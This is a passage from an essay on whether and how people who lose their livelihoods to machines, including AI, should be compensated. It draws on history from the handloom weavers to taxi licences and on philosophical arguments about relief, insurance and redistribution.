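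The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, came largely from these trades. Dong (2017), in *Policy Responses to Technological Unemployment*, notes that they protested exploitation and their working conditions more than the machines. In 1812 Parliament made breaking a stocking frame a capital crime.

Cotton weavers also asked for a legal minimum wage, which a Commons committee rejected in 1808 as "wholly inadmissible in principle". Three years later another committee considered giving them public money. In its report, in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, the committee lamented their distress but concluded that grants to one class of people would do no good and would raise "expectations unbounded in extent". It added that any argument for holding back labour-saving machines would once have applied equally to the loom itself.

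### Twenty million pounds

In 1835 the Scottish MP John Maxwell asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill to regulate weavers' wages (Hansard, *Hand-loom Weavers*). He described a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and now earned 5s 6d for longer hours. His main argument was that Parliament should give weavers the same protection it gave landowners and distillers against foreign competition.

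Another supporter, William Gillon, said that the weaver's property in his labour deserved as much protection as any other property. John Bowring, who opposed the bill, also appealed to property. He argued that if the law fixed a man's wage, it would treat the man's labour as something other people could dispose of. Bowring took ownership to mean the liberty to sell one's labour on any terms a buyer will accept, while Gillon needed a claim-right to a decent price, which owners don't usually have.

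Opponents also thought the bill would hurt the weavers. Bowring said fixed wages had already driven much of the silk trade out of Spitalfields in London. William Clay claimed a whole family of weavers could still earn about 25 shillings a week, more than a farm labourer earned.

In the same speech, Gillon challenged the government to propose £20 million for the weavers, the sum Parliament had voted to slave owners in 1833 when it abolished slavery in most of the empire. That was about 40% of the government's annual spending. Shared among 240,000 weavers, it would have come to £83 each, or nearly six years' pay at 5s 6d a week. The government made no such proposal, and the House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce even his wage bill.

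Like the slave owners, the weavers had lost something through an act of Parliament, which repealed their wage law in 1813 without paying them. This counts against defending the difference on the ground that the weavers had lost only customers. Parliament recognised a planter's property in other human beings but not a weaver's property in the price of his cloth.

A royal commission began investigating the weavers' condition in 1837. History of Information records that the economist Nassau Senior completed its report in 1841. One commissioner thought the weaver's best friends were those who would "advise and assist him to transfer his labour" to another trade. *The Industrial Revolution* treats even this help as a job more for charities than for the state.

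Weavers abroad had less hope of help. Those in Dacca in Bengal, whose muslins had been famous for centuries, had no member of Parliament to argue for them. The United States bought nearly 800,000 pieces of Indian cotton cloth in 1800 and fewer than 4,000 in 1830, and many Indian weavers starved. Bowring told the House about Dacca, and he thought this collapse proved that no wage law could save a trade from a better machine.

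### Ricardo changes his mind

MPs who opposed the bill told the weavers to find other work, but the economist David Ricardo had come to doubt that there would always be enough of it. In 1819 he told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he wrote that replacing human labour with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers" (quoted in Shackleton 2018, *Robocalypse Now?*).

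Ricardo explained the danger with an example. A capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities, with which he pays his workers. In a normal year they produce goods worth £15,000. He takes £2,000 of this as profit and has £13,000 left to employ them again.

One year he sets half of them to build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is as rich as before, because £7,000, £7,500 and £5,500 still add up to £20,000, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

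The example depends on the capitalist paying for the machine by cutting the fund for wages. Ricardo thought that in practice capitalists often paid for machines out of new savings, which would do workers less harm. He also warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad. He had come to believe that machines could hurt workers, but he still thought employers should be free to use them.

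Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers influenced Ricardo. He had rejected a similar argument from the economic writer John Barton in 1817. He entered Parliament in 1819, when the weavers' protests were at their height. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that the weavers changed his mind.

Shackleton takes the view more usual among economists that falling prices leave people with money to spend on other things and so create new jobs. He points out that at least as large a share of the British population has paid work now as a hundred years ago. This is a good answer, at least for past machines, to the fear that machines will use up all the work, but it does not address the losses of a weaver who was thirty in 1806. Acemoglu and Johnson find that average real wages in Britain hardly rose before the 1820s, and probably not much until the 1830s,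 when he would have been at least in his mid-fifties.

### Telephone operators and their younger sisters

Records of the weavers are too poor to show what happened to individuals. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses much better data on American telephone operators and separates the women who lost their jobs from those who would have taken such jobs later.

In 1920 operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T replaced most local operators with equipment that let callers dial for themselves. It converted one city at a time, often for reasons largely unrelated to the local labour market. Lawrence in Massachusetts switched to dialling in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare cities that had switched with cities that had not, using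 2,846 places with at most 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940.

To follow individual women from one census to the next, they used family trees from a genealogy website, because most women changed their names when they married. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later:

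- Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators still, a fall of about a third.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work.
- Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than they would otherwise have had.

The last figure may understate the loss. The census did not ask about income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay in each occupation and could not see whether a former operator earned less than her new colleagues.

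The next generation did much better. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. They instead became typists, secretaries or waitresses, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that their wages fell much. The recovery was weaker in factory towns and during the Depression.

If later entrants do as well as before, total employment barely changes, even though some older operators never worked again. Compensation would have had to go to the particular women who were displaced, and most seem to have received little more than help finding work. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to look for openings. A 1933 US Women's Bureau report followed 78 displaced operators for a year. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, many at lower wages after a time without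 work.

### Taxi licences

Taxi owners' licences looked much more like property. Many cities limited the number of taxis, so a licence could sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and drivers borrowed heavily to buy one. When Uber and similar companies arrived, licence prices collapsed.

In *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2016), taxi owners argued that Chicago had taken their property by letting these companies operate under lighter rules. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in an opinion by Richard Posner, who had come up with the example of the two petrol stations. The city would have had to pay if it had confiscated the taxi licences, but Posner held that a licence gives its owner a right to run a taxi, not to keep out other kinds of transport. In the same way, a licence to run a coffee shop doesn't entitle its owner to close a tea room. Even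 a patent, he observed, does not stop a rival from inventing a different product that takes the patent owner's customers.

The Gloucester schoolmasters lost in 1410 partly because they could not show that they held an exclusive privilege. The Chicago owners had bought a privilege that many of them thought was exclusive, but they lost because it was narrower than that.

Governments elsewhere paid without waiting for a court to make them:

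| Place | Main payments to licence owners | What the payment depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, Australia | A$100,000 for the first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more | Number of licences |
| New South Wales, Australia | A$20,000 for each of up to two licences, and later A$150,000 for each Sydney licence | Number and place of licences |
| Quebec, Canada | About C$814 million in all | What the owner had paid for the licence |

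The two Australian states called the payments "assistance" to help owners adjust to reforms that had made their licences worthless or nearly so. The term did not imply that they owed the money, and Australian states have no constitutional duty to pay even for property they take. Quebec came closer to admitting a debt when it abolished its licences in 2019 and refunded what people had paid for them. Many owners wanted the licences' market value before Uber arrived, which was higher, and in 2024 a trial judge ordered the province to pay about C$144 million more.

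All three governments raised money through a small charge on each ride, so passengers, who had gained most from the competition, helped to pay the people who had lost from it. The equivalent for the translator would be a small charge to her former clients for each page of AI translation.

The payments went to licence owners. Many drivers rented their taxis from someone else, and they could lose as much of their income as an owner who drove, but they got no payment. An investor who owned several licences and never drove could get several payments.

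Australian drivers did get money in another way. More than 8,000 taxi and hire-car owners and drivers sued Uber for starting its service in several states with drivers who lacked the licences the law then required, and in 2024 Uber settled for A$271.8 million. Because they were suing over law-breaking, they didn't have to claim a right to be free from competition, and drivers who had never owned a licence could sue too.

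### Workers who lost to imports

The best measurements of what displacement costs workers come from research on layoffs. In "Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers" (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania records to compare people who had left a struggling employer after at least six years there with similar workers who had kept their jobs. Five or six years after leaving, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less.

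Losses also depend on the unemployment rate at the time of the layoff. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. In 2011 they estimated the men's lost earnings over the following twenty years, giving less weight to later years. The men lost an average of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

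Since 1962 the United States has had a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lose work to imports. President Kennedy argued that the government was lowering tariffs for the good of the whole country, so the people hurt by the cuts should not have to bear the full loss. For the first seven years no group of workers qualified, because they had to prove that a tariff cut was the main cause of their loss. Congress loosened this requirement in 1974.

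In the programme's later form, three workers, their union or their employer could petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If it had, the whole group could get retraining and up to 130 weeks of income support, including ordinary unemployment insurance. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years.

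If the programme had covered freelancers, the invented translator could have received $10,000 towards a two-year loss of $50,000, provided she was 52 and had lost her clients to cheaper translators abroad. She would have received nothing for losing them to a machine at home. In 2019 Senator Gary Peters proposed extending the programme to workers who lose their jobs to automation, but Congress did not pass his bill.

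Evaluations disagreed about how well the programme worked. A large 2012 study for the Department of Labor matched participants with similar unemployment insurance claimants in the same areas. Over four years, the participants worked and earned less than their matches. Some of that gap was to be expected, since people aren't earning while they are in class, but the participants may also have had worse prospects from the start.

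Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in "Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?" (2018). Some of the government's investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so whether a group got help depended partly on who handled its case. Workers approved because they got a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those refused because they got a strict one. This is more convincing evidence that the help worked, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later found that the payments for older workers also raised employment and earnings, and probably paid for themselves.

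The programme was always small compared with the losses. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the effect of Chinese imports on American regions in "The China Syndrome" (2013). For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by 23 cents per resident, while disability benefits, which are not tied to trade, rose by about $8.

Congress let the programme lapse in July 2022, and the Department of Labor stopped approving new groups. Most of the better evidence for the programme had appeared by then.

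### Payment by agreement

Some workers got protection by bargaining for it before the machines arrived. Dong reports that American unions in the 1950s and 1960s mostly accepted automation and tried to get something in return. Under a 1963 contract, Kaiser Steel could install any machines it wanted but could not lay anyone off as a result. It had to move displaced workers to other jobs or keep them on a paid reserve. Dow Chemical retrained its displaced workers and paid for the training with its savings from automation.

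Dockworkers on the American west coast did even better. In 1960 their employers agreed to pay $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay, and in return the union gave up work rules that had kept new methods out. The employers were in effect paying the dockworkers for the freedom to mechanise, because the dockworkers could otherwise have closed the ports.

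American law also gave unions some say in decisions to automate. In a 1969 case that Dong describes, an employer replaced three union members with automated equipment without consulting their union. The National Labor Relations Board ordered the employer to bargain over the effects on the three and to consult the union before making similar investments. The board faulted the employer for acting without the union, but it did not call automation itself a wrong or give the union a veto.

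### Who has lost to AI so far

Generative AI has been in wide use only since late 2022, so nobody can yet measure ten-year losses like those of the telephone operators, but there is early evidence of smaller ones. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) compared freelancers on Upwork whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writing and editing, with others whose work it couldn't do. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the first group got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest.

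Machine translation, an earlier kind of AI, had already affected translators. In "Lost in Translation" (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate faster or more slowly. They estimated that without it, about 28,000 more translation jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023. Because those jobs never existed, nobody can identify the people who would have held them.

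The most discussed study, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from the payroll company ADP for millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations (16% in a later version of the paper). Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Critics suspected that the cause was higher interest rates, which had cut hiring by technology firms, but the result held when the researchers excluded those firms and when they compared workers within the same firm.

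In "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, linked the answers to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic likewise found no general rise in unemployment among exposed American workers, but they found some sign that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

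These results fit together if employers have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners. People who already had jobs would then see little change, which is roughly what the Danish records show. The reverse happened with telephone operators, when women already in the job suffered and younger women found other work. But BIEN's count for May 2026 alone was tens of thousands of announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI, which suggests that people with jobs may not stay safe. Those figures depend on what employers choose to say, and a firm that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI.

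So far, most payments connected with AI have been based on rights that predate it. Under a contract the American actors' union won in 2023, studios need an actor's consent to make a digital copy of him and must pay to use it. If a studio wants to use a wholly artificial performer instead of a human, it must tell the union and bargain with it, but the contract sets no payment for the actor who would have had the part.

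In a case published by Beijing's labour authorities in December 2025, a company used AI to replace a man who collected map data and then dismissed him, arguing that circumstances had changed so much that his contract could not continue. The arbitrators held that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice and not a change of that kind. In China, an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully normally owes two months' pay for each year of service. A freelancer who lost the same work to AI would have had no employment contract to enforce, and a graduate whom the company never hired would have had an even weaker claim.

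### What the payments followed

Most of the people who received money could produce a document, such as a taxi licence, a union agreement or an employment contract. The slave owners had registers of the people they claimed to own. Having a document seems to have mattered much more than the size of the loss. Weavers lost about three-quarters of their income and got nothing, while an investor with four taxi licences in Victoria could collect A$250,000.

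Governments also paid more readily for losses caused by their own decisions. They had abolished slavery, cut tariffs and changed taxi rules, but they had not invented the power loom. This explains why an American could get help after losing a job to Chinese imports but not after losing it to a robot. Chicago is an exception, because the city changed its taxi rules and the court still awarded the owners nothing.

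Political power might explain the pattern as well as property does. Slave owners and their allies sat in Parliament. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and most weavers still could not in 1835. The dockers could stop trade along a whole coast. Since people with recognised property often had influence too, we can't tell from these cases which of the two got them paid.

Past payments are an even poorer guide to who ought to have been paid. If payment proved a just claim, the slave owners' claim would be one of the strongest in British history. The people they had enslaved had been forced to work without wages for generations, but received none of the £20 million. The Act that freed them also made most of them go on working for their former owners, largely unpaid, until 1838.

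## Compensation when nobody did wrong

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that disappointed competitors have no right to be spared their losses. Yet in *The Principles of Political Economy*, published eleven years earlier, he said that governments have a duty towards people who lose their work to machines. He thought machinery benefited workers as a class in the long run and rarely hurt them even in the short run, because employers introduced it gradually and paid for it out of new savings. For example, compositors and pressmen soon outnumbered the copyists whom printing had put out of work. But the new jobs did little for the copyists themselves, and Mill accepted that almost every improvement puts some group out of work. He wrote that legislators could have no more legitimate object of care than people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". If machinery ever spread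 so fast that it seriously reduced the funds for employing workers, he thought legislators would have to slow it down.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different parties' duties. *On Liberty* frees the AI firm from any duty to hold back for the translator's sake, while the *Principles* gives the government a duty to help her afterwards. Similarly, a hospital has to treat a patient even if nobody deliberately infected them.

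It is less clear whether Mill had relief or compensation in mind. He spoke of "alleviating" the harm, which suggests relief, and named no amount. But "sacrificed" suggests something more, because other people benefit from the change that took away the translator's living, while nobody benefited from the patient's illness.

### Debts without wrongdoing

People sometimes owe compensation for things they were right to do. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who finds a locked cabin. The hiker smashes a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone thinks the hiker is justified in doing this but should still pay for the window, the food and the furniture.

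Feinberg explained the debt using the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. You infringe a right if you do something its holder has a claim against your doing, and you violate it if the infringement is also wrong. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it.

A well-known legal case has the same structure. In November 1905 the ship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. No tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), a majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had shown good judgment, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". The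 judges said the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock.

Both examples show that someone can be owed payment even when nobody is at fault. But they are of limited use to the translator, because the cabin and the dock belonged to someone. Feinberg added that if the hiker infringed no right of the cabin's owner, he could hardly have a duty to compensate him, although the owner might still deserve sympathy or charity. If nobody has a right to customers, the AI firm infringed no right by winning them.

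The shipowner also needed the dock, because without it the ship might have drifted ashore. If the AI firm used licensed text, it doesn't need the translator in this way. It could have sold its service just as well if she had never been born, so although it gains when she loses, the gain doesn't come from using something of hers.

Even for damaged property, lawyers disagree about how widely the case applies. Two of the Minnesota judges dissented, arguing that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk that a storm will trap one there. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, thinks that philosophers have read far too much into the decision and denies that people must pay for property they destroy to save a life. Christie cites an English case from 1877 in which the tide drove an abandoned ship against a dock,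 causing more than £2,800 of damage, and the House of Lords held that the owner was not liable without fault. The dissenters' argument resembles Hicks's view that people should allow for the risk of new inventions, and it would apply even more strongly to a translator, who never owned what she lost.

If nobody infringed the translator's rights, any claim she has to compensation needs another basis. Philosophers have suggested three: she made plans that institutions encouraged, she would have insured against the loss if she could have, and other people should not keep all the gains from a change that ruined her.

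### Plans that institutions encouraged

The philosopher Allen Buchanan discussed the importance of settled expectations in "Distributive Justice and Legitimate Expectations" (1975). People can't train for a career, take out a mortgage or raise children without relying on institutions to stay roughly as they are. A government that keeps upsetting such plans does people a disservice, even if each new arrangement is better than the last.

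But expecting something is different from being entitled to it. The translator may have expected to keep her clients the way a farmer expects rain. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations for Public Administration* (2017), the political theorist Alexander Brown argues that an expectation's legitimacy depends on whether a public authority was responsible for creating it. Courts sometimes protect such expectations. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home where it had promised severely disabled residents they could live for life.

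Suppose the government ran a campaign in 2020 telling school-leavers that the country would need translators for decades, and lent them money to train. A graduate who spent 100,000 on the course could reasonably ask the government for some of it back. She would have a much weaker case for 25,000 a year until she retires, because the government promised a need for translators, not a particular income. A translator who entered the profession long before the campaign would have no claim based on it. An AI firm could also create a legitimate expectation if, for example, it sold translators an expensive course on its drafting tool and assured them that it would never sell directly to their clients. If the firm then sold to those clients, the translators could complain that it had broken its assurance.

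The theory needs some limit on what people may expect. British law had encouraged slave owners to rely on owning other people, so an account based only on official encouragement would support compensating them. It would also give nothing to people who planned sensibly without official encouragement.

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow objected to this kind of compensation for a different reason. In "An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions" (1986), he argued that paying people for losses from changes in the law works like insurance, with the same drawback that people who expect to be paid take less care to avoid the loss. He saw no reason to treat the risk of a new law differently from the risk of a new competitor.

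For example, a student might be choosing between translation and nursing. Translation pays 60,000 a year, but there is an even chance that AI will soon push her into a job that pays 35,000. Nursing pays 50,000 either way.

| | Translation, on average | Nursing | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 47,500 | 50,000 | Nursing |
| Full compensation | 60,000 | 50,000 | Translation |

If pay reflects what her work is worth to others, nursing is the better choice for society by 2,500 a year. A promise of full compensation leads her to choose translation, and taxpayers pay an average of 12,500 a year for a risk she could have avoided.

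This is a strong argument against promising today's students that they will never lose by choosing an exposed career, but a much weaker one against paying someone who trained in 2000, since no payment now can change what she studied then. Kaplow's reasoning still suggests a risk in paying her, because students will learn to count on rescue if governments regularly provide it. A government could reduce that risk by announcing a date after which new entrants will get only ordinary relief.

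Kaplow took it for granted that people bear their own market losses and asked why losses from new laws should be different. Someone who thinks governments should cushion people against new laws could use the same comparison to argue for cushioning them against new machines. Where private insurers sell no cover, as Korinek and Stiglitz found for workers facing new technology, people can't weigh security against caution for themselves. Public insurance would also make them less cautious, but it might be worth having if it covered only part of the loss.

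### Insurance nobody could buy

Dworkin developed the idea of insurance into a theory of justice. He imagined a community where wealth is fairly distributed, everyone is under forty, and a disease strikes people at random after that age. If they can all buy insurance on the same terms, some will buy a lot and others none, and nobody can complain afterwards about the level of cover they chose. In the real world people start with unequal money and unequal risks, so Dworkin proposed giving them roughly the cover they would have bought in a fair market.

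In 2022 the political philosopher Tom Parr applied this method to automation. In his version of the imaginary market, everyone has the same sum to spend and knows the average person's risk of losing work to a machine, but not their own. Governments can't find out what each person would have bought, so they could follow the choices of an average buyer.

Most people work mainly for the money, so they would want an income if they lost their jobs. But nearly all also value other things about work, such as being good at something difficult, the company of colleagues and the approval of customers. Parr concludes that unemployment benefits alone would not satisfy them. They would also pay for retraining, and for economic policies that create jobs for people who have retrained.

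The method has an advantage for people who don't want the state to decide how others should live. In Parr's argument, the government funds retraining because most people would have paid for it. If it did so because work is part of a good life, it would be taking sides against people who would rather have free time. He also thinks the method gives clearer guidance than Rawls's principle of favouring the least advantaged. That principle counts both income and positions of responsibility but doesn't fix how much each matters, so it may not settle whether the last million of a budget should go to benefits or retraining courses.

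Whether people would choose courses over cash depends on how well the courses work. Suppose one worker in ten will lose 25,000 a year. Insurance that replaced the whole loss would cost every worker 2,500 a year for as long as the losses lasted. Suppose also that a course costing 20,000 gets half of those who take it into jobs at 50,000 instead of 35,000. Cover for the course would cost each worker 2,000 once. The course would raise displaced workers' pay by an average of 7,500 a year, so it would pay for itself in under three years. If it helped only one in ten of those who took it, it would take more than thirteen years to pay for itself, and a 58-year-old translator would be better off with the cash. American retraining for workers displaced by imports has had mixed results, which is a reason to offer both courses and cash.

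Parr uses the imaginary insurance policy to estimate how people would share a risk if none of them knew who would be unlucky, which is a reasonable test of whether the actual sharing is fair. Nobody bought this insurance, and Dworkin himself had criticized Rawls's theory on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, but Parr's argument doesn't depend on the policy binding anyone. Using an average is harder to defend to somebody who would have bought nothing and now pays taxes for other people's courses.

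### New opportunities as a condition

Parr (2022), in *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering those who gain from automation. He argues that we can embrace automation so long as we create new job opportunities to compensate the people whose livelihoods it destroys. This condition is stricter than the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change can pass even if the losers receive nothing.

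The condition needs a standard for how good the new opportunity must be. If any job will do, the condition is easy to meet, and the translator, who already has the job at 35,000, has no further claim. If the job must be as good as the one she lost, the condition may be impossible to meet for someone near the top of her profession. A workable standard probably lies in between, such as a real chance of finding, within a few years, a job that uses some of her abilities and pays most of what she used to earn. By that standard, a society that sells her clients cheap translations and leaves her to find whatever work she can has not yet met the condition.

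### A lifetime of other people's losses

In a 2008 New York Times article, the American economist Steven Landsburg argued that the public owes nothing to people who lose work to foreign trade, since they have benefited from trade all their lives. He asked whether someone who finds cheaper shampoo online should compensate the local pharmacist, or a tenant who moves to a cheaper flat should compensate the old landlord. He assumed that nobody thinks so, and saw no reason to compensate workers whose customers buy from abroad.

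The same argument applies to machines. The translator wears clothes made on power looms and makes phone calls without an operator. She never compensated the weavers or operators out of what she saved, and she probably booked her holidays online without thinking about her travel agent.

The economist Dani Rodrik argued in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011) that people's attitudes to a loss depend on how it came about. They accept it when a businessman ruins a rival by working harder and inventing a better method, but many object when he does it by using a foreign supplier whose staff work twelve-hour shifts in dangerous conditions. The two cases may look the same to an economist. Rodrik also estimated that removing America's remaining tariffs, which were already low, would shift about $50 of income between groups for every $1 of net gain.

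Neither point helps the translator much if she lost to an honest firm. The firm invented a better method, and people accept losses of that kind. Her loss of 25,000 also accompanies a net gain of 31,000, so she loses only about 80 cents for each dollar of net gain. Rodrik's reply works better for someone who lost to a firm that copied her work, or for the translator if she has no other job and matches the AI's price, because then there is no net gain.

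Landsburg's argument has a different weakness. It shows that the translator is better off than she would be without progress, but so are her clients and neighbours, most of whom have not lost a career. Suppose a village agrees to build a series of roads, each of which improves everyone's life and runs through a different family's garden. The family whose garden goes last has gained from all the earlier roads. That family could reasonably ask the village to share the cost of the garden, even though it would be unreasonable to object to the road itself.

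Landsburg could answer that the village never paid the other families, and that the last family did not offer to pay them either. This weakens any claim that society owes compensation to the translator in particular. But it is a poor reason never to start sharing such losses, since any new arrangement will begin too late to help some people.

### Whether the state may take the money

Even people who agree that someone should help her may object to the means. Chomanski (2019) argues in *Massive Technological Unemployment Without Redistribution* that a moral duty to help the victims of mass unemployment doesn't justify taking anyone's property by force. If I ought to give my hungry neighbour some bread, it isn't obvious that a third person may break into my kitchen and take it for them. Chomanski also thinks that large-scale redistribution may be unnecessary, partly because automation will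 lower prices. He claims only that this is no less likely than the mass suffering others predict.

Feinberg's hiker is an awkward case for this view. Caught in a three-day blizzard, the hiker shelters in an absent stranger's cabin, eats his food and burns his furniture, and most people approve. Serious need can therefore justify taking property without the owner's consent. Chomanski could reply that the hiker has to repay the owner, whereas people who receive benefits normally don't, and that the tax continues long after a blizzard would have ended. These are good reasons to keep such taxes modest and to help people support themselves again, but they don't show that the owner may keep the cabin locked and let the hiker freeze.

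The comparison gives the least support to the most expensive payments. The hiker may break in to stay alive but may not take the owner's silver to make up for a bad year at work. Similarly, someone who accepts taxation only in emergencies could support relief for a destitute translator but oppose restoring any lost income to one who still earns 35,000.

Private charity also leaves people dependent on the donor's goodwill. In a note, Chomanski acknowledges the worry that donors could impose arbitrary conditions on those they help, even if they seldom did. A displaced worker with a legal entitlement does not have to please anyone in particular.

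### Keeping the job or paying the person

A robot tax, which makes it more expensive for firms to replace workers with machines, could protect jobs so that fewer people need compensation. Moser (2021), in *Gerechtigkeitsüberlegungen zur Robotersteuer*, distinguishes three reasons people give for it: to make firms bear the costs they cause, to correct an inefficiently high level of automation, and to raise money. The last reason conflicts with the others, because a tax that stopped all automation would raise no money.

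Moser doubts that anyone has done displaced workers an injustice that the tax could make amends for. Like defenders of the liberty view, he thinks customers break no duty by buying what is cheaper. He also thinks inventors seem to do humanity a favour by reducing the work needed to produce things. Some managers may deserve blame for reckless mass layoffs, but that doesn't make every labour-saving machine an injustice.

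Moser also thinks the tax would fall on the wrong people. Without it, competition would turn lower costs into lower prices. Poor people spend nearly everything they earn, so they lose the most relative to their income when a tax prevents those price cuts. Giving priority to the worst off, or making sure everyone has enough, is a good reason to help the unemployed, but an income could do that just as well as a protected job. The case for preserving the job itself therefore depends on work having a value that money can't replace, which he thinks is open to dispute.

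In the translator's case, a tax high enough to stop the switch to AI would save her 25,000 a year but cost her clients and the AI firm a total of 56,000. Keeping her job is therefore better than paying her the 25,000 only if she values the work itself, apart from the pay, at more than 31,000 a year. She may value it a great deal, but she would probably accept a further 31,000 a year to give it up.

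There are better arguments for a more limited tax. One is the worry about lost spending in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which doesn't depend on the moral value of work. Another is that many governments tax wages heavily and give firms tax relief on machines, so a machine can be cheaper for the firm without being more productive. In an article for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, Parr repeats an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. A shopper at a self-checkout scans goods more slowly than a skilled cashier, but the tax system can still make it worthwhile for a supermarket to dismiss the cashier.

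Parr agrees that taxing only such unproductive automation would be sensible, but he doubts that governments can identify it, since nobody knows how people will use a new machine or what its long-term effects will be. Moser rejects a robot tax but supports abolishing the tax relief, which would not require officials to judge individual machines. A cashier who lost her job because of a tax break also has a stronger complaint than one who was replaced by a better machine, because her government helped pay for the machine that replaced her.

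Delay can be valuable when change comes too fast for people to adapt. Parr thinks most people would not buy insurance that worked by slowing automation, because they would lose too much of automation's benefit, but he makes an exception for when the pace is extremely rapid, much as Mill did.

### The neighbour who never had a career

Suppose the best job left to the translator pays only 15,000 a year. Her neighbour has cleaned offices for twenty years and has always earned that much. In that time, she earned 1.2 million and he earned 300,000. Full compensation would give her 45,000 a year and him nothing. For the same money, the government could give each of them 22,500.

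These figures make full compensation very hard to defend. It pays most to people who used to earn most, and it assumes that the old distribution of income was worth restoring. If the translator didn't deserve 60,000 a year and had no right to it, the fact that she received it for a long time seems a weak reason to favor her over a man who never did.

Still, some differences between them could matter. She took on rent and loans when she could afford them. If the payments come to 20,000 a year, she can't meet them on her new income, while he has arranged his life around the little he earns. Her plans also failed at an age when it is hard to make new ones. People buying insurance in advance would probably want some protection against a sudden fall in income, as well as against always being poor, which is why unemployment insurance in many countries replaces a share of the former wage.

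These reasons justify extra help for a limited time. After a few years, she has had time to move to a cheaper home, and the remaining difference between her and someone who never had the chance is that she remembers being better off. That is a real loss, but it's not obviously worse than never having had the chance. The reasons also allow a cap on the help, because a surgeon whose income falls from 300,000 a year also needs time to adjust but can do so on less than that.

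Automation took the translator's work and not the cleaner's, but he may also have a claim to a share in the gains. Displaced translators have to work somewhere, and if many of them apply for cleaning jobs, his wage may fall from 15,000 to 13,000 even though no machine can do his work. A scheme that paid only people replaced by a machine would compensate the translator but exclude him, as well as a graduate who never found a first job.

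The fairest arrangement seems to be relief for everyone in need on equal terms, plus a smaller, temporary payment for people who have suddenly lost their livelihood. When money is short, relief should come first. The translator can reasonably object if society does nothing about her loss of income, but not if it feeds her neighbour before restoring her standard of living.

A basic income would treat the two of them alike and spare officials from deciding who counts as displaced. In notes for a Bank of England workshop, Parr (2018) argues that it could partly pay for itself by replacing smaller benefits and avoiding the expense of means tests. But it would give her no extra help with her rent and loans in the first year unless the government also kept some form of unemployment insurance.

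### What money cannot replace

The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation in "Theories of Compensation" (1989). One gives people another means to the same end, as when an insurer replaces a stolen car. The other helps them enjoy something else, as when a court awards someone who has lost a garden enough money for a holiday. The second kind may leave a person just as satisfied overall, but it doesn't give back what she lost.

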